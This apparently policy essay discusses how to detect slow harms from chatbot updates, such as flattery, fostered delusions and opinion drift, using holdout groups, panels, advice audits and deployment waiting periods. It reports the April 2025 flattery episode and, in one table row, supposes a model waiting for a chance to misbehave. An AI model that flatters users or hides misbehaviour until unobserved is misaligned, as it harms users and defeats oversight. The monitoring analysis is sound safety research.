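Companies often release an update to some users before others. A holdout group is a random set of users whom the company keeps on the old version to compare with everyone else. Because the group is random, the company can measure whether an update increases a harm without already knowing the harm's base rate. Suppose five in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a normal year, and an update raises this to six. The company could detect the increase by following about 860,000 people in each group for a year. It would still have to find out who became ill, through surveys or through medical records that users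 had agreed to share.

OpenAI compared two such groups before its April 2025 update, but it measured what users liked. A better test would run for months and also ask about sleep, friendships and money. It would still miss any flattery already present in the old version. It would also tend to understate effects on opinions, because users of the new version may pass their changed views on to people in the holdout group. And a company could not ethically keep people on a version it knew to be dangerous.

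Outsiders can run a small experiment of this kind without a company's help, as Hewitt and colleagues did. Their control group chatted about travel. People's views on policy were further apart after the policy discussions than before, by more than chance would normally explain. But the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the discussions drove people apart. The researchers suggest using their method to monitor models, and outsiders could repeat the experiment with each new release.

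#### Panels

A panel puts the same questions to the same people year after year. It needs fewer people than a survey that draws a new sample each time, because each person's earlier answers serve as a baseline. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether support for a policy has risen by one percentage point more among chatbot users than among non-users. If she questioned new people each time, she would need about 78,400 in each group. If she questioned the same people again, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.8, she would need about 15,700.

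A panel can measure the effect of using chatbots at all, which a holdout group can't. But panel members choose for themselves whether to use them. Someone who has just been through a divorce might start talking to a chatbot and also start drinking more, and the panel would show both changes together even if the chatbot didn't cause the drinking. The people who come to most harm may also stop answering, as Jacob Irwin probably would have during his 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

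#### Audits of advice

Auditors can run an advice audit before anyone has used the model. They could copy the method of Pradhan and colleagues, which takes 24 replies per question, or 5,280 for all 220 questions, few enough to repeat for every release. The method starts by making the model choose a side, so unlike the usual industry test, it can distinguish a model that sets its opinion aside from one that has no opinion.

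An audit can detect a slant only on the questions it includes. Auditors could draw new questions from what people actually ask, and keep some secret so that companies can't train their models for the test. They would also need to test long conversations. Even then, they would need an experiment to learn whether the slant changed anyone's mind.

#### Pooled counts

Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the classifiers so that other companies could run the same search. If several companies had done so each month, the increase in mid-2025 would be easier to interpret. A rise at Anthropic alone would be a reason to look at its new models and its users, while a rise at every company would suggest that people had changed how they used chatbots.

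Differences between companies at a single moment would be harder to interpret, because a companion app and a coding assistant attract different people. Companies also have a reason to report low numbers. An independent body could check for this by giving every company the same test conversations and comparing the results.

### Effects nobody has named

Audits and pooled counts work only if someone thought of the problem in advance. A holdout group has a better chance of revealing an effect that nobody predicted, because the company can compare the two groups on everything it measures. It then has to distinguish real effects from chance differences. If it checks 1,000 outcomes at 5% significance, about 50 will appear to differ even if the update did nothing.

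A stricter standard solves this but requires more people. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,000 outcomes to about 5%, the company needs roughly three times as many, which for a one-point shift in opinion means about 120,000 in each group instead of 39,200. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, though it might have trouble persuading so many people to answer a long survey.

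The company could also compare the groups without first listing outcomes to measure. It could train a program to guess from people's messages whether they have the old version or the new one. If the program guessed correctly for 50.5% of 100,000 new users, its accuracy would be above the 50% expected by chance by more than three times the typical random error. The update must then have changed something about what people write. Investigators would still have to find out what changed, and it might be harmless. For example, people might write shorter requests because the new model understands them better.

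A broad panel can also reveal unexpected effects, but more slowly and with more doubt about the cause. Its advantage is that it can detect effects shared by every version of every chatbot.

### When almost everyone uses AI

That advantage depends on having non-users to compare with. A panel of 30,000 people, half of them non-users, could detect a difference of about one point in the earlier example. If only 2% of people still avoided AI, the same panel would include 600 of them and could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more. Those 600 would probably be unusual. They would still read posts and news that AI had helped to write, and talk to friends who used it.

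Researchers could pay a random group of users to stop using chatbots for a month, but this would show only the effects that wear off within a month. They could compare heavy users with light users, though people who are already lonely or ill may use chatbots more. They could also compare countries that adopt AI quickly with those that adopt it slowly, but only until the slower countries catch up.

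A company can still use a holdout group, because this compares two versions of a chatbot and doesn't need non-users. But if each version is compared only with the one before it, the company could miss a shift that builds up over many updates. Suppose ten updates in a row each move opinion by 0.3 points in the same direction. To detect any one of these shifts, the company would need about 436,000 people in each group. If it kept the same holdout group on the original version throughout, it could detect the total shift of three points with about 4,400 in each group. But few people would willingly use a chatbot ten versions out of date, and those who did would become less and less typical.

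Some comparisons are possible only if researchers collect the data early. They can't go back and ask people what they thought before they used a chatbot, or collect unassisted writing from a year when everyone used one. A panel study that starts while many people still don't use chatbots is therefore much more useful than one that starts after the first alarming result.

### Would a waiting period help?

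Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the process by which AI companies use one model to build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation under which developers would have to wait before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The legislation would also include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days itself, and that the period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

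Ninety days is about a quarter of the 11-month working estimate for how long people took to recognise chatbot delusions. The table shows what a company might detect if it released the model to the public and began measuring on the first day of the wait.

| Effect | Within 14 days? | Within 60–90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| A slant in advice, on questions the auditor asks | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious change in manner, like the April 2025 flattery | Yes, it took 3 days | Yes |
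| A rise in a known harm that shows up in single conversations | Probably, if reviewers are ready | Yes |
| Delusions that build up over weeks of use | A few early cases | Probably, if someone is looking |
| Opinion drifting by 0.1 points a month | No | Only with a huge holdout group |
| Growing dependence, or the loss of skills | No | Probably only early signs |
| A model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave | Only if it slips | Only if it slips |

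Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks, so cases like his could begin and end within a 60-day wait. The 13-year-old girl's messages went back three months, about as long as the longest initial wait Amodei suggests. The opinion drift would amount to only 0.3 points in 90 days, the same as one of the ten steps above, so the company would again need about 436,000 people in each group to detect it. Detecting it with monthly polls of 1,000 people would take 29 months.

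The proposed wait restricts how a company uses a model internally, but doesn't require a public release in the meantime. If the company didn't release the model, an audit could still find a slant in its advice, but nobody could observe its effects on ordinary users. The wait would then end before most of the harms in the table had begun.

It would be unfair to judge the proposed wait only as a way of finding slow harms, because its other main purpose is to slow AI progress. Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", like the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is fairly short because researchers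 could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and recommends a longer wait. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Those extra months would also help with slow harms, because people would have more time before AI became powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. Four months is only about a third of an 11-month lag, but it could be enough where people would otherwise act slightly too late.

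*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It should perhaps grow as models improve, because problems involving long tasks, memory or many AI agents working together are harder to find in short tests. annawang also mentions an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that only AI trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research. Nine months would cover most of the 11-month estimate but would do little about the slowest opinion drift.

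The wait could also end when a company meets certain conditions, an option that annawang raises. For slow harms, these could be auditing the model's advice, having people check a sample of flagged conversations, and setting up a holdout group that will run for at least a year. A company could meet all of them within 90 days, though the holdout group's most useful results would come much later.
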